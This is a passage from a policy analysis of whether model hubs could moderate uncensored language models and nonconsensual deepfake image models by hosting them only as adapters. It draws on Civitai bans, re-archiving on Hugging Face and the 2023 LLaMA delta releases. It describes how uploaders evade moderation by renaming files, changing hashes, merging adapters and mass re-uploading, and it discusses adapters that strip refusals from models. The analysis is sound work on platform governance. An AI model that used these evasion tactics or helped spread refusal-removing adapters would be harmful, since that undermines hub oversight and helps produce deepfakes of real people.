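A reviewer who opens an adapter can see which parts of the model the producer changed and by how much. The reviewer can get the same information from a 16-bit checkpoint by subtracting the base model's weights, so adapters help most when the alternative is a quantised copy, where rounding hides small changes. In either case, somebody has to load the model and test it to find out what the changes do.

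Some adapters also contain notes about their training. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, examined the 40,000 most downloaded models on Civitai. They could work out what kind of program had captioned the training images for about 11,000 of these models. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one sexual term in those captions. Moderators could use such notes to find models that need a closer look, but an uploader who knew this could delete the notes.

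### The case for adapters

Adapters would help a hub most if they replaced the redistributors' copies as well as the producers' originals. Users could combine an adapter with a quantised copy of the ordinary base model, so they would not need a separate uncensored GGUF file.

In the 10a Labs data, 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies would become 3,471 adapters, a 70% reduction in repositories. At 200 megabytes each, the adapters would take up about 0.7 terabytes. This is the best case, since some originals can't become small adapters, but half that reduction would still be a big improvement.

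With so few files, a hub could gate and label models in ways that are impractical now. To gate a typical huihui-ai model, Hugging Face has to find the original and about nine copies on other accounts. If the model existed only as an adapter, Hugging Face could gate one repository, and the restriction would apply whichever size of the base model the user chose. A label would also be more precise because it would be on the file that removes the refusals, so a company could allow Alibaba's unchanged model on its network and block the adapter.

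Hash matching would also work better, because people who share an adapter have little reason to convert it to another format. After removing an adapter, the hub could automatically reject new uploads of the same file.

GitHub can act on a project and its copies together because it records the source of each copy made with the site's "fork" function. In *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which GitHub received in March 2023, Meta alleged that most or all of the copies of a project infringed its rights as much as the original did. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. A model hub that recorded the source of every adapter could act on copies in the same way, as long as people made them through the site rather than downloading the file and uploading it under a new name.

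### What could go wrong

All these benefits depend on people not merging the adapter. A redistributor could merge a popular adapter, quantise the result in several sizes and upload everything within a day. The hub would then be storing full copies again, and if the redistributor didn't mention the adapter, the hub would also lose the link between the copies and the adapter.

Small files are as convenient for people who evade moderation as they are for the hub. The 0.7 terabytes of adapters would fit on one external hard drive, while today's uncensored repositories probably take up hundreds of terabytes. One volunteer could therefore keep every uncensored adapter and re-upload any that the hub deleted. People could also email the 8.6-megabyte file in Suiche's proposal or send larger adapters through a chat service, and a hub couldn't monitor or stop either.

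If a developer withdrew a base model to disable an uncensored adapter that depends on it, everyone who used the base model lawfully would lose access too. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone, for example, had almost as many downloads in Sokhansanj's data as all the uncensored repositories together.

Withdrawing the base model probably wouldn't stop people from using its adapters. In 2024, Microsoft deleted its model WizardLM 2 a few hours after release because its researchers had missed a required test for toxic outputs. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. An adapter made for WizardLM 2 would have worked with those copies. A popular base model that had been online for months would be even harder to withdraw.

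A hub might have more success if it removed a specialised base model. Most of the celebrity adapters that Transformer discussed were for two pornographic image generators, BigLust and ReallyBigLust. Removing those two generators would make many adapters harder for new users to run, although it would also affect people who used the generators without depicting anyone real. Uncensored language models mostly come from general bases such as Qwen and Llama, so a hub has no similar specialised base to remove.

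### What happened with image models

Image models are the best test because their users have shared adapters for years. Wagner and Cetinic counted 221,304 adapters and 9,948 full checkpoints on Civitai in January 2025, so about 96% of the models on the site were adapters. If the adapter format by itself made harmful models rare or easy to remove, Civitai should have had few harmful models.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", which together had 14.9 million downloads. Nearly all were for making realistic pictures of identifiable people. In a closer study of 2,083 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. Some of the people depicted were barely public figures, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

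LoRA made these models easy to produce. Some creators used as few as 20 photos of a person, and according to one tutorial, an adapter could be finished in 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. The small files were also easy to publish in large numbers, and one user had uploaded 975. As full checkpoints of Stable Diffusion XL, a popular base model, they would have taken up about 7 gigabytes each, or almost 7 terabytes in total.

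In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Two months later, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that volunteers had uploaded more than 5,000 such models to Hugging Face. The volunteers organised the work on Discord, a chat service, and some shared a program that copied models from one site to the other in batches.

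On Hugging Face the models had names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so searching for a celebrity's name didn't find them. The volunteers set up a separate website where people could enter a model's old name, former address or hash and get a link to the new copy. Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to find and remove the files. 404 Media's reporter found the models by looking up entries from a list of deleted models that Wagner and Cetinic had supplied.

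Wang, Xu and Lin later found 997 harmful image models that were no longer on Civitai but were still available through CivArchive. Like 404 Media, they didn't say how many of the surviving models were adapters, but other figures allow a reasonable estimate:

| Group of models | Number | How many were adapters |
|---|---|---|
| "Celebrity" models on Civitai, up to December 2024 | 34,439 | At least 27,549 (80%), and probably nearly all |
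| Deleted Civitai models of real people on Hugging Face, July 2025 | Over 5,000 | Probably nearly all |
| Harmful image models on eight hubs, up to May 2026 | 23,947 | 22,806 (95%) |
| Models removed from Civitai but still on CivArchive | 997 | About 950, if they were typical |

The 80% figure is probably too low because it counts only models that their uploaders tagged "LoRA". In January 2025, Civitai's data included 33,804 adapters marked as depicting real people, almost as many as all the "Celebrity" models. Transformer also noted that many of the models on Hugging Face were technically LoRAs. The estimate for CivArchive is less certain because Civitai may have removed full checkpoints more or less often than adapters.

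These cases show that people can preserve adapters after a ban, but they don't show that the ban failed. The 5,000 models on Hugging Face were about a tenth of those Civitai had deleted. The true number preserved was probably higher, because 404 Media could find only models listed on the volunteers' website. By May 2026, Wang, Xu and Lin had searched eight hubs and could identify only 935 models that uploaders advertised for imitating real people. Their keyword search would have missed many models with names like "Test model", but the ban probably still made deepfake models harder for casual users to find.

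The small files also kept the archive cheap. At 200 megabytes each, 5,000 adapters need 1 terabyte of storage. The same number of Stable Diffusion XL checkpoints would need 35 terabytes, more than three times the maximum that Hugging Face includes in an individual subscription. Volunteers could have split the checkpoints among several accounts, but that would have taken much more time and probably some money.

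Archivists don't always give each adapter its own page either. Wang, Xu and Lin traced 3,820 archived files to 942 Hugging Face repositories, and about a third of those repositories held more than 100 model files each. Moderators can't gate one adapter in a shared repository without restricting everything else in it, but they can deal with hundreds of files at once. Only 424 accounts had uploaded the 3,820 files. If Hugging Face suspended those accounts, that part of the archive would be gone until somebody uploaded it again.

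Deleting an adapter also has less effect when people can order a replacement. On Civitai, users could offer a reward for a model they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found 289 such requests for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men. Wang, Xu and Lin describe a commission business, mostly for pornography and copyrighted characters, that advertised 914 completed orders.

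Each celebrity adapter adds a particular face, so there is demand for thousands of them. Removing refusals from a language model is a general change, so one good adapter for each popular base model might satisfy most users. A hub would then have far fewer adapters to watch, but volunteers could also save copies of them more easily.

The image studies are also a poor guide to how much an adapter changes a model's behaviour. Wang, Xu and Lin gave harmful requests to 170 of the modified models and to their base models. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, pictures from the base models averaged 3.07. Pictures from the modified models averaged 3.42 on the subjects the models were made for, or 3.49 when the prompts included the special words that activate them. The base models already produced many harmful pictures, so there was little refusal to remove. In Sokhansanj's test of language models,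 by contrast, the modified models complied with far more unsafe requests than the unmodified ones.

### The language models published as deltas in 2023

In 2023, some language-model developers published only their changes to Meta's LLaMA model, for legal reasons. Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers on 24 February under a noncommercial licence. Someone leaked it on 4chan a week later, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Meta sent takedown requests. Researchers who had built models on LLaMA could publish their own work, but they had no right to distribute Meta's weights.

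Stanford therefore released its Alpaca model as a "weight diff", a file of differences that users had to combine with LLaMA. LMSYS, a research group with members from several American universities, did the same with its chatbot Vicuna on 30 March. The group used these differences, or deltas, "to comply with the LLaMA model license", according to the documentation for its FastChat software.

These were full deltas rather than small adapters, so they saved no space. LMSYS's *vicuna-13b-delta-v0* repository is 26 gigabytes, as big as the complete model. They were also inconvenient, because rebuilding the 13-billion-weight version took around 60 gigabytes of memory by default, which few home computers had.

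LMSYS released the deltas for Vicuna version 1.1 on 12 April. The upload history of LMSYS's *vicuna-13b-v1.1* (2023) shows that TheBloke, then one of the busiest redistributors, uploaded a complete model the same day. TheBloke explained in *Vicuna 13B 1.1 HF* that the copy came from merging the deltas with LLaMA, and linked to 4-bit versions for people with less memory.

In *Vicuna-13B-V1.1*, uukuguy (2023) recorded merging and uploading the model on 16 April. By 22 April, winglian had uploaded a copy of TheBloke's version as *vicuna-13b-1_1-hf* (2023), and its history still contains TheBloke's uploads. The account eachadea had also published a merged version, so at least four accounts had the complete model within ten days of the deltas' release.

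A user noticed that two of these copies had different sizes and asked why in a thread called *eachadea/vicuna-13b-1.1 vs TheBloke/vicuna-13B-1.1-HF*. TheBloke found that a fault in the conversion software had made the model 37 gigabytes instead of 26, and replaced the files. To be safe, TheBloke also remade the 4-bit version. The new file was the same size as the old one but had a different hash, probably because the quantisation software had changed slightly since. A hub that had banned the first file by its hash would not have recognised the second, even though nobody had remade it to evade a ban.

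LMSYS itself stopped using deltas after less than three months. On 22 June it released version 1.3 as a complete model, although it was still based on the original LLaMA. LMSYS's own account now hosts the version 1.1 model that TheBloke had uploaded.

The same thing happened to Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley. TheBloke's *Koala* lists the commands used to merge the published differences with LLaMA, including one that downloads LLaMA from TheBloke's own Hugging Face account. Meta's restrictions on LLaMA had already failed by then, so they couldn't stop anyone from completing Koala. The evidence for Alpaca is thinner. Hugging Face lists one fine-tuned model and one adapter derived from Stanford's file, but it would list a merged copy only if the uploader had named the source.

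The deltas let researchers publish their work without distributing Meta's weights, but complete models still appeared on the hub, even though sharing them probably broke Meta's licence. A rule that relied on uncensoring adapters staying separate from the base model would have even less legal support for a base like Qwen3.6-27B, whose licence lets anyone merge an adapter and publish the result.

Today's adapters are much easier to use than the 2023 deltas, which weakens the comparison between them. Adapters are small, and some programs load them automatically, so fewer people would need a merged copy. But one account was enough to supply a complete Vicuna to everyone else, and the redistributors who now convert uncensored models use far more automation than TheBloke did in 2023.

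### A norm, a discount or a requirement

Hugging Face could encourage adapters without requiring them. It could ask producers who train an adapter to publish it instead of merging it into the base model, and to name the exact version of that model. This would work only if popular programs such as Ollama could load an adapter as easily as a complete model. The large redistributors would also have to cooperate by linking to the adapter instead of merging it, or at least by naming it on any merged copy. Since a few accounts make so many of the compressed copies, Hugging Face could start by talking to a handful of people.

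A norm of publishing adapters instead of full models would be worth trying because it would save space and take little effort. It would have almost no effect on producers who want to avoid moderation, and the people most willing to follow it probably already describe their models honestly.

Cheaper storage for adapters would give producers little incentive to publish them instead of full checkpoints. At $12 per terabyte, a 54-gigabyte checkpoint costs 65 cents a month to store, and a 200-megabyte adapter costs about a quarter of a cent. Most producers have published only one uncensored model, and those with free accounts pay for neither version. Even if Hugging Face stored adapters for free, a producer with one such model would save less than a dollar a month by switching.

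The discount would matter more to large redistributors, some of whom have run out of space. But they upload complete models because users ask for them, and to change that, the hub would have to give users the same convenience itself. It could store the adapter and the base separately and build a complete file in any size on request. Users would no longer need a redistributor, and if the hub disabled the adapter, it would stop offering every size at once.

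This would give a hub more control than a discount alone, but the hub would need computing power to build the files and would send out just as much data as before. Users could still upload what they had downloaded, although they would have less reason to. Hugging Face would also be making uncensored models itself instead of just storing other people's, which could weaken its legal protection as a host.

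The strictest option is to accept modified models only as adapters. Applying this rule to all modified models would disrupt most of the hub, because they make up nearly all its language-model data and fewer than a quarter of the repositories in the ZipLLM sample held adapters. Small adapters can't exactly reproduce many of the other modified models, so the hub would have to accept full deltas, which save only about half the space.

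Hugging Face would also have to detect merged models that uploaders described as new. Comparing weights could catch many full checkpoints, but it works less well on the compressed files that most uncensored repositories hold. Other hubs would need the same rule, or redistributors could merge the adapters and publish the results there. Ollama would be particularly important because many applications rely on it.

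Limiting the adapter requirement to uncensored models would exempt other uploaders. However, Hugging Face would first have to identify the uncensored uploads, including those not named as such. If it could do that reliably, it could label or gate the full checkpoints directly, and requiring adapters instead would mainly save disk space.
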